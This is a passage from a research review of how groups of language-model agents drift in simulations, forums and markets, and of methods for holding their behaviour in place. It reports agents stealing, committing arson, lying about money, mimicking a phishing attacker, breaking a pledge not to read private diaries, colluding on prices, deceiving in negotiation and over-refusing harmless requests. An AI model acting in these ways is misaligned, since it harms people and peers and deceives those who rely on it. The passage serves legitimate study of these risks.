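The term g is the agent's own leaning on the question, which the model estimates from the text of the persona and the question. For example, if a = 0.5, b = −0.2 and g = 0, an agent with four friends in favour, one friend against and two unfriendly contacts in favour has h = 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1, which gives it a 75% probability of being in favour.

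El and colleagues fitted these quantities to observed changes of opinion and then tested the model on new questions. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. To correct for this, the scores give equal weight to agents that switched and agents that stayed, in each direction. Under this scoring, the no-change rule gets only 50% when predicting the next round.

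The table gives the scores on networks the model had not seen. The last column shows the best score from three simpler rules for forecasting the whole run, which assume that nobody changes, that agents ignore each other, or that everyone responds to the group's average opinion.

| Language model and questions | Next round | Whole run | Whole run, best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, politics | 86.3% | 77.2% | 64.0% |
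| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 3n, politics | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 80.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, politics | 78.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 85.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | 80.8% | 69.5% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 76.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

The model predicts the next round well in every case. Its forecasts of the whole run, which use only the initial opinions, are less accurate. For three of the eight combinations, they are at most one point better than a simple rule. The method also worked on a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It scored about 80% for the next round and 67% to 70% for the whole run.

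The model is better at forecasting how often each kind of outcome occurs. El and colleagues sorted communities by whether they kept their initial majority, reversed it, lost it, formed a new one or stayed divided. The model's predictions for the share of communities with each outcome were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The model does not reliably predict which outcome a particular community will have. When El and colleagues reran the same agents with the same question and network, the outcome was often different, which limits how well any model could predict it. The model also overestimated how often individual agents switch back and forth.

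The first majority in a community sometimes changed. On mathematics questions, communities moved from a wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and in the fitted model, agents with the correct answer had more influence. On political statements, majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left, although nobody had instructed the agents to favour correct answers or right-leaning positions.

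*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which language-model agents failed to reach the consensus predicted by the DeGroot model, a simple model of opinion in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions.

The success of *Physics of Agents* also depends on its agents seeing only the latest messages, so that nothing accumulates from round to round and the rule for how they respond to each other stays the same. They exchange messages but do not coevolve in the sense defined by Zong and colleagues. Agents that store lessons or rewrite their own instructions may gradually change that rule, so a model fitted to early rounds could fail in later ones.

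### Teams that rewrite their own instructions

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, studied agents that do change in this way. The agents worked in teams to answer questions that required searching the web, understanding a large codebase or reading documents. A chair received each task, called on the other members and submitted the answer. After a batch of tasks, each agent updated its own skills, memory or prompt. In most conditions, agents also wrote notes about their teammates. The team could then change its roles and rules, but the model weights stayed fixed.

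Hwang and colleagues varied the team's composition by giving a stronger language model to every member, to none, or only to the member in the most critical role. They combined this with four sets of rules:

- Under the baseline rules, agents wrote no notes about each other, and the team adopted every proposed change.
- Under collaboration, agents shared freely and reviewed each other's proposals.
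- Under conformity, the chair alone decided, and nobody else could object.
- Under competition, agents shared little and saw how their contributions compared, and the top scorer became the next chair.

Teams rarely improved under the baseline rules. With the best combinations of rules and members, they scored up to 25 percentage points higher than a strong agent that had evolved alone. The best rules depended on which agents were in the team. However, picking the highest of many noisy results, as the 25-point figure does, tends to exaggerate the effect.

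In the successful teams, authority passed to the most capable member and most of the others stepped back. This is partly built in, because the competitive rules give the chair to the top scorer, while the other three sets of rules keep the chair fixed. The member who ended up leading also did better than the same model that had evolved alone. This comparison with a baseline without interaction, which the collusion game lacks, suggests that agents can learn something useful from their teammates.

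Before keeping a change to the team, the system compared the old and new versions on 20 test problems. It reversed the change only if the new version did clearly worse, such as solving 8 or fewer when the old one solved 10. A change that cut the true success rate from 50% to 40% would still pass about 40% of the time. Hwang and colleagues chose a loose standard because rerunning the same team changed the result on about a third of the problems. The check also measures only task success, so it would miss a change that made the agents less honest without lowering the success rate.

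## Observation: agent communities and markets left to run

Controlled experiments usually give agents a narrow task and a fixed number of rounds. Some researchers have instead left agents alone in simulated towns for weeks, or studied forums and markets where people were already using agents or pricing programs. These observations cover a much wider range of behaviour, but they rarely include a comparison that would show why the behaviour changed.

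### Emergence World

In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten language-model agents in each. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, publishing, voting on laws and searching the internet (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). They also kept memories, diaries and notes about each other, but the models' weights stayed fixed.

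Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned when their peers voted to reward their work, but could also steal. The town had rules against theft, violence and arson, but the software included tools for all three.

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Every town had the same roles and starting conditions. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report.

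| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

A town with little crime can still go badly. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days.

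Emergence AI ran each condition several times and reports the same general pattern each time. It does not say how many runs it did, and its figures come from one run per condition, so readers cannot calculate how much the counts vary by chance. The counts also differ between documents. Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations in the mixed town, while the company lists 352. Akkil and colleagues also put the arson total for one agent, Flora, at 28 in a table and 56 in the text.

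The prompts probably contributed to the disorder. They told agents that they could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, but also that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to manufacture conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" was instructed to take what it could. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", so an agent that set fire to a building might have been playing a character. The contrast between towns still shows that the models responded very differently to the same prompts, but the crime rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave in an ordinary office.

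Akkil and colleagues note that the towns had diverged within a week, and suggest that early data could predict how a group of agents will turn out. But the towns used different models from the start, so early differences may only reflect the choice of model. A better test would run many towns on the same model and check whether the first few days predict which ones collapse. Akkil and colleagues also say that outcomes cluster around a few types, but they gave each of the five towns a different label, so their results cannot show clustering.

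### Did the Claude agents learn to break rules?

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company presents this as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but says it is not making causal claims about the models.

The evidence consists of three acts by one agent. Kade, a Claude agent with the role of "risk researcher", broke no rules for nine days. Flora, a Gemini agent, then burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in total.

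Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude-only town, and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If the underlying rate had been 3 in 4,122 in both towns and actions were independent, Kade would have had a 26% chance of committing none in the Claude-only town. The nine other agents there also committed none, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But that town had no arsonist, so Kade never faced the same provocation.

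Kade may therefore have had the same disposition in both towns and met someone to retaliate against in only one. If Kade had learned a new norm, it should also have affected how Kade treated agents who had done nothing wrong, but all three recorded acts targeted Flora. Researchers could test this by adding a scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents, removing it after a week and checking whether any thefts continued.

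The Grok agents changed far more and in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to restraint by a "low-violation majority", though elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions are defensible because two of the ten agents committed 216 of the 237 violations.

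Another explanation is that the Grok agents in the mixed town had fewer neighbours who would fight back. In the Grok-only town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor on the first day. Anchor punched back within a minute, and a long series of retaliations followed. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini. Grok agents also held only three of the ten roles there, so their jobs differed between the towns as well as their neighbours.

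Even agents with the same model and the same neighbours behaved differently. Among the Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor three.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which Emergence AI links to the deaths of seven agents. Mira, who was responsible for 43% of the violations, had cast the deciding vote for her own removal. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents might have begun to restrain themselves, but a simpler explanation is that there were fewer of them.

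The clearest change over time was in the Claude-only town, where agents started to lie about money. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when it still had some. An automated classifier found no deception in the first nine days and then flagged 29 messages. Akkil and colleagues checked these against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 as false pleas, more than in any other town. The other 11 came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would check them.

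Behaviour drifted among agents that all ran on the same model, but the sample is small. The 29 messages come from only about six episodes, because a plea to five agents counts as five messages. The agents may have learned that such pleas worked, or they may have given more weight to the risk of running out of credits later on. Comparing how often earlier pleas, true or false, brought in credits would help separate these explanations.

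### The sequel

Emergence AI began a second study on 29 June 2026 with newer models and eight towns, seven with a single model and one mixed. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study, describes three shocks that the researchers staged:

- On day 4, the agents began to receive phishing messages that offered free credits.
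- On day 10, a false notice announced that human lawmakers were planning to shut down advanced AI, including the town.
- On day 13, a search tool appeared that let agents read each other's private diaries. Its description openly stated that it came from a security breach.

In the Gemini town, one agent identified the phishing attack within minutes and the community received a warning. The attack still drained the town's money, and the agent that had identified it went on to copy the attacker's style to get money from its neighbours. In the Mistral town, three agents saved material from the attack in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. None of the towns removed the attack's traces.

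Correct information also had surprisingly little effect after the false shutdown notice. Agents in the DeepSeek town disproved the notice in 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days they made more than 500 queries in which they still treated the shutdown as a real threat. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of them. Stored text can evidently keep influencing agents after one of them has shown it to be false.

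The towns differed most in their use of the diary search. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. A Qwen agent declared that it would not read other agents' notes and then read them six times. In the GPT-5.5 town, none of the 11 searches targeted another agent's notes. One agent there publicly promised not to look for blackmail material, and another offered a reward for proof that anyone had used leaked information in a vote.

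Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that each town ran only once, so differences between models could partly be luck. There was also no matching town without the shocks. One result resembles the earlier study's. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, although it used a newer version of Grok. This suggests that some broad outcomes may be repeatable even when details are not.

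All eight towns developed their own jargon. In each case, a single agent introduced an expression and others adopted it within days. In the GPT-5.5 town, "clean null" came to mean that someone had searched properly and found nothing, and agents used it 863 times. "The ledger remembers who", a warning that past actions would count against an agent, appeared 4,927 times in the Mistral town.

Press reports made stronger claims. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) relays the company's claim that agents tried to conceal their activities. Gazzetta.gr reports that more than 40% of messages in some towns were unintelligible, and that Claude agents avoided the word "contact" after a ban on communicating with outsiders. Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming-game experiments, replies that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole new language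 or hid their conversations on purpose. Some messages were compressed, and others used shared metaphors or technical terms with no clear meaning. A message can be hard for people to read because its writer is saving words, and it might be clear to someone who had read the previous week's conversations.

Behaviour as well as vocabulary can spread among agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Baronchelli, some recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined because helping the group seemed useful.

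Emergence AI recommends building safety into the software around agents instead of relying on the agents' judgement. After the first study, it called for "formally verified safety architectures", which would use mathematical proof to show that certain actions are impossible. Qubit notes that the company sells business services based on this approach. The recommendation is sensible in principle, because an agent that cannot transfer money to a stranger cannot be defrauded that way even if it fails to recognise the fraud. But neither study compared towns with and without such protection, so neither shows how well it works or how much useful activity it would prevent.

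### Moltbook

Emergence AI knew which model ran each agent and what its prompt contained, but observers of Moltbook know much less about the agents there. Moltbook is an online forum, launched in January 2026, where language-model agents post, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to read. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. Each agent has a human owner, who can choose its model, write its personality and tell it what to post.

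Wang and colleagues claim that an isolated society of agents cannot stay safe while it evolves. They illustrate this with selected Moltbook conversations, which they sort into failures of reasoning, alignment and communication. The examples show what appeared on the forum, but not how common it was or whether it became more common. Moltbook was also not isolated, since owners could intervene at any time and agents could bring in material from elsewhere.

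It is also unclear how many of the posts came from agents acting on their own. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimates human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake at regular intervals, and a person who prompts one in between disrupts the rhythm. The paper measures this irregularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours has a coefficient of 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a coefficient of 1.3.

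The study traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, such as agents apparently founding religions or declaring hostility to humans. None began with an agent that was clearly autonomous, and three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human prompting. The study also found that four accounts had written roughly a third of all comments.

Timing is only a rough guide to whether a person prompted an agent. An agent might post irregularly because it responds to events, and an owner can tell an agent once to promote a religion and then leave it to do so on schedule. The method can misclassify some independent agents as prompted and miss instructions that owners gave in advance. Even so, it shows that the most famous posts are poor evidence of what agents do without people.

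Quantitative studies of ordinary posts have more mixed results. Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to social rewards such as upvotes and quickly converge on the style of each community, but show little emotional reciprocity and engage weakly in dialogue. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that individual agents changed little in response to the agents they interacted with, even though the forum's average content soon stabilised.

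These results are compatible if agents copy the style of the page they are reading but keep little of it when they move to another. An agent might write a solemn post in a philosophy group because the posts above it are solemn, then write a normal bug report elsewhere. This would be a response to context, not a lasting change in the agent. The response to upvotes is also hard to interpret, because the owner may notice a popular post and ask for more like it.

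A forum can also drift when new agents arrive. Suppose 1,000 agents devote 5% of their posts to religion, and 9,000 newcomers who post equally often devote 20% of theirs to it. Religion's share of all posts rises from 5% to 18.5%, although no agent has changed. To detect change in the agents themselves, researchers need to follow the same accounts over time, check that their owners have not switched models or rewritten their instructions, and compare them with similar agents that do not read the forum. Without that information, the Moltbook studies are better at describing how a community changed than at explaining why.

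### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Markets offer clearer evidence because an agent's objective is easier to identify. A pricing program usually pursues profit throughout, so any drift is in its behaviour rather than its goal. The danger is that several such programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, an outcome economists call tacit collusion.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learners can collude in a simulation. In its main example, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each chooses from 15 prices in every round. If each firm chose the best reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each.

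Each firm uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q of how much profit, now and later, each price will bring in each situation, where the situation s is the pair of prices from the previous round. After charging price a and arriving at the new situation s′, it updates its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in s′]

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on future profit. Each firm stores 3,375 estimates, one for each combination of 225 possible situations and 15 prices. It tries random prices often at first and less often over time.

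Calvano and colleagues measured how far the firms' profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

(average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The result was generally between 70% and 90%. At 85%, each firm earns about 0.32. The programs were not instructed to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program then cut its own price, and both gradually returned to roughly their earlier prices. Such a response can make undercutting unprofitable. If both firms are charging the monopoly price, one can earn the most in a single round by cutting its price to about 1.66. It would earn 0.41 that round, a gain of about 0.07, but a single round at the competitive price afterwards would cost it 0.11. When they set the programs to give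 little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared.

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that high prices can instead result from programs that explore too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. The cause matters to a regulator because better learners would undercut more if poor exploration keeps prices high, but might punish undercutting more effectively if the programs are colluding.

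Another limitation is that the programs learned slowly, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change per hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Companies could shorten this by training the programs in simulation first, but the simulated market would have to resemble the real one.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have to report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed records of prices. They had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in three habits:

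- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how large its price changes were
- how quickly it responded to a nearby rival

If a fuel station changes its price four times a day for years, then within a month starts changing it ten times a day and responding to rivals' price changes in minutes instead of hours, it probably has new software. Assad and colleagues classified a station as an adopter if at least two of three pricing habits changed abruptly at around the same time.

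Something that affects a station's margin, such as the end of a local price war, might also lead it to adopt software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand, since a head office's decision to buy software for the whole brand should not depend on conditions in one neighbourhood.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations adopted. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, estimated a 28% increase when both stations in a two-station area adopted and no increase when only one did. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

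The main uncertainty is whether the researchers identified adopters correctly. If a fifth of the stations they labelled as adopters had not adopted, and the errors were random, a true increase of 10% would look like 8%. Errors that are not random could raise or lower the estimate. For example, a station might be mislabelled as an adopter because a new manager changed its pricing habits, and the same manager might also have decided to stop undercutting a rival.

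The 2020 version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. That delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, but owners could also have adjusted the settings during that time. If both stations bought their programs from the same supplier, similar software might also have kept prices high without the programs adapting to each other. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the programs' settings and update histories as well as sales records.

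### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learners. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in a market like the one in the Calvano study. Each agent saw past prices and profits and left itself written plans for later rounds, while its weights stayed fixed. The agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude.

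Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much the agents charged. Both versions told agents to seek long-run profit, but agents charged less when the prompt also reminded them that undercutting a rival usually sells more units. Fish and colleagues found that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The models' training data may have included text about price wars, which could explain why they need hundreds of rounds to reach high prices instead of hundreds of thousands. Some of the effect could then also be present from the start rather than emerge from the interaction. A useful control would pair each agent with a seller whose prices never respond to the agent's.

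Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that prices can stay well above the competitive level even without the threat of retaliation. This can happen when one seller uses a learning rule with vanishing regret and the other never reacts to its rival's prices. A regulator who looked only for punishment of undercutting would miss such cases.

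Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported a simulation in which language models ran competing vending machines, with instructions to maximise their bank balances. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors to propose common prices, and they agreed. As in the collusion game, colluding served the goal the models were given, so the result is not evidence of a new goal.

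Real sellers are likely to differ more than the agents in these simulations. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language-model sellers set prices 22% above the competitive level when they were alike, but only 10% above it when some cared less about future profit, and 7% when some had less access to data. Adding competitors or pairing language models with Q-learners also lowered prices. Differences in model size did not lower prices, because one model tended to lead on price and the other to follow.

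## Intervention studies: attempts to hold behaviour in place

Researchers have tried to limit drift by keeping old opponents in training, by tying agents to human behaviour, and by checking an agent's changes before keeping them. Most of these methods worked at least partly. But in several of the tests, no other agent kept adapting, so we know much less about how the methods perform in groups where every agent adapts.

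### Archives of past opponents

In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a hall of fame, an archive of the best individual from every generation, to stop coevolving populations from losing the ability to beat older rivals. New individuals compete against members of the archive as well as current rivals. The method fixes only the stored champions, so the current populations can still change freely.

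Keeping only the last few champions is simpler, but an archive of ten generations does little to prevent a cycle that takes 20. Champions from neighbouring generations also tend to resemble each other. A hall of fame that keeps every champion avoids both problems but soon becomes too large to play against in full, so programs usually play a sample. If 5% of the stored champions use a trick, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 60% of the time. AlphaStar's league reduced this problem by more often choosing opponents that the current program tended to lose to. If each champion with the trick were ten times as likely to be drawn as each of the others, the chance of missing them all would fall to about 1.5%.

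An archive may not stop the newest champion from cycling. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each new champion is the best reply to the whole archive. The champions will keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors, but each move's share of the archive will approach a third. A developer who deployed only the newest champion would get a program that always plays the same move. Picking a champion at random from the archive for each game would be much safer.

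Researchers have tested archives against adapting opponents more than the other methods, because they designed archives for that purpose. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame, an archive of earlier champions, and found that later individuals improved on earlier ones more reliably with it. This is unsurprising, because selection directly rewarded beating earlier champions. Outside opponents, such as the human-written warriors in Core War, are a harder test. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) compared four methods on this kind of test, and only the one they had designed produced this progress from earlier to later individuals.

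*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) extends the approach from single champions to varied collections of strategies. The two sides take turns, each evolving a new collection against fixed strategies from the other. The illustrated run lasted 20 generations of 100,000 evaluations each.

Training agents against an archive of earlier versions helps them retain what they learned, but it cannot correct a bad objective. Suppose a company trains sales models to win customers' approval and has each one compete against a hundred earlier versions. If exaggeration wins approval, training will produce a model that exaggerates more effectively than all of them.

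### Anchors to human language

An anchor is a fixed outside reference that pulls adapting agents back when they drift. Human language was an early choice of anchor, because when agents talk only to each other, nothing keeps their language intelligible to people.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both agents scored nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised bargaining to earn more points. When both partners kept learning, their messages moved away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one partner and gave the other one training update on human conversations after every four updates from bargaining practice.

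This kept the wording close to human. The learner's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. However, its bargaining skills did not transfer well to people. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because it reached a deal with them in 67% of negotiations instead of 77%. Its human partners' average score fell further, from 5.8 to 5.0. This narrowed the gap between the two sides, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

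Some agents also learned to deceive by pretending to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later give it up as a concession. They did this in ordinary English, so keeping their wording close to human language would not prevent it. Because one partner was frozen, the experiment can't show whether human data alone would keep two learning agents intelligible.

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) tried changing the reward for agents that discuss objects in images. The agents' messages became easier to interpret, but language drift remained the main problem.

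Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, let both agents learn. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward depended only on how well the second could produce the correct German, so the English in between could turn into a private code. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues added a second term to the reward:

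log p(correct German | message) + β × log p(message)

The second probability comes from a fixed language model trained on ordinary English, and β sets how much it counts. This anchor favours fluent English but doesn't check its meaning. Lee and colleagues imagine an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". It might send "floopy globber" without an anchor, and a grammatical sentence about democracy with the fluency anchor. They therefore added another reward for messages that a separate model could match to a picture of the scene.

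The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these runs was trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no anchor | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, picture anchor | 14.2 | 26.2 |
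| Both learn, fluency anchor | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, both anchors | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without an anchor, the task score rose while the English collapsed. Using both anchors prevented most of the damage and improved the German. Freezing the first agent preserved its English completely, but the German score was 5.5 points lower than with both anchors.

The English scores reflect more than drift, because the agents had first learned from talks but the test sentences were image captions. With a language model trained on captions, the English score rose to 25.1 even without pictures, perhaps partly because the agent had picked up the style of captions. Lee and colleagues used the German score on separate data to decide when to stop training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the agents trained for much longer.

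*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) introduced seeded iterated learning, which uses human data only at the start. A model trained on human text becomes a teacher and practises the task for a while. A student then imitates the teacher's messages and becomes the next teacher. The idea is that regular language is easier to imitate than the odd habits a teacher has just picked up, so many of those habits are lost. The method beat standard baselines at both preserving the structure of the language and solving the task. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes this set-up as closer to human experience.

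In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) compared seeded iterated learning with a method that keeps mixing human examples into training. The mixing method could fail late in training, so a short test might have missed the problem. Seeded iterated learning was worse at predicting human text, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument about isolated systems, because each new student can learn only from the previous teacher. Combining the two methods reduced both weaknesses.

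Both agents adapted in the translation game, but unlike the bargaining agents, they shared a goal, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

### A penalty for leaving human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time and compete for a majority of 34 supply centres, often needing each other's help. DORA, a program that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. One plausible reason is that its strategy relied on other players following conventions it had developed with its copies.

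*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), by Anton Bakhtin and colleagues, describes agents that stay closer to human play. (In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages.) An imitation model trained on human games estimates the probability π_human(a) that a person would make each move a. The agent then chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

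expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_human)

Here KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in this case the sum over all moves of π(a) ln[π(a)/π_human(a)], which grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. For a single decision, the best probabilities are proportional to

π_human(a) × e^(r(a)/λ)

where r(a) is the expected reward from move a. The agent therefore starts from human habits and shifts towards moves that earn more. The number λ sets how far it shifts.

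Suppose a player can choose between a bold move and a cautious one. The bold move earns 1 point more, but people choose it 10% of the time. The table shows how often the agent would choose the bold move.

| λ | Chance of the bold move |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

If λ is too high, the agent copies human mistakes and rarely finds anything better, which is one form of the loss of creativity that Ecoffet and colleagues describe. If λ is too low, the agent may become as hard to cooperate with as DORA.

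The penalty also offers limited protection against a flawed reward. It can stop an agent from abandoning human behaviour for a small gain, but a large enough error in the reward will overcome it. If people make a move only once in a million times, an agent with λ = 0.2 will still choose it half the time when it appears to earn about 2.8 points more than the alternative. However, the agent will never choose a move to which the imitation model gives a probability of exactly zero.

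A penalty of this kind can stop cycling. If both players in matching pennies are subject to it, and the human players they imitate choose heads half the time, continuous learners spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it forever. But imitating human habits can make an agent exploitable. For example, if the matcher's human model chooses heads 80% of the time, the evader's chooses it 50% of the time, and λ is 1, the matcher settles at about 67% heads. A new evader with no penalty could then win about 0.35 points per round on average by always playing tails.

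In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the Diplomacy agent each averaged a higher score than every person who had played more than two games. The human players could adapt to the agents, but the agents' weights were fixed, so the tournament did not test what happens when both sides keep learning.

Developers now train language models with similar penalties, usually for diverging from an earlier version of the model rather than from a model of human play. Of the two training methods in the collusion game, DPO derives from an objective with a KL penalty of this kind, and the original version of GRPO includes one directly. Collusion still rebounded after training because the agents were then learning from their prompts, and a penalty on weight changes does not affect that learning.

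*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* also returns to the older method of mixing in human data. The model that sets problems receives a few human examples, and the solver trains on both human and generated problems. This at least gives both models a reference that their own training doesn't change.

### Safe memories for agents that learn on the job

Agents that keep learning after deployment may have no fixed part that could hold their behaviour in place. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that every part of such an agent can change, including the part that checks for attacks.

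The April 2026 study *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* kept the agents' weights fixed and changed only their memory. Agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home, stored lessons from them, and later received the most relevant lessons in their prompts. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests. In the browser tests, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

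The content of the lessons mattered, and longer prompts did not explain the change. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. Each lesson looked harmless. For example, one agent had learned that it should find and activate key components such as lighting. When asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, it used this lesson to plan both steps.

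Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, came from lessons that mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer. Before those lessons, the agents had failed to carry out the harmful request because their output was badly structured.

The longest run, of more than 800 steps, used a single model, Qwen3-32B. The model's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or about 20 extra failures in 657 test cases. The increase was small, but the rate never returned to its starting level.

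As a remedy, the researchers let agents store examples of refusing harmful tasks. This greatly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer of them. Storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave intermediate results in the household tests. Agents with a memory full of refusals seem to learn to refuse more often without learning exactly when to refuse. The researchers did not test agents that learn alongside each other, and they acknowledge that their tests may not capture such settings.

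### Which version should run?

A system can also test each revised version of an agent and select which one to use. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how such a system can detect a failure and still keep running the faulty version.

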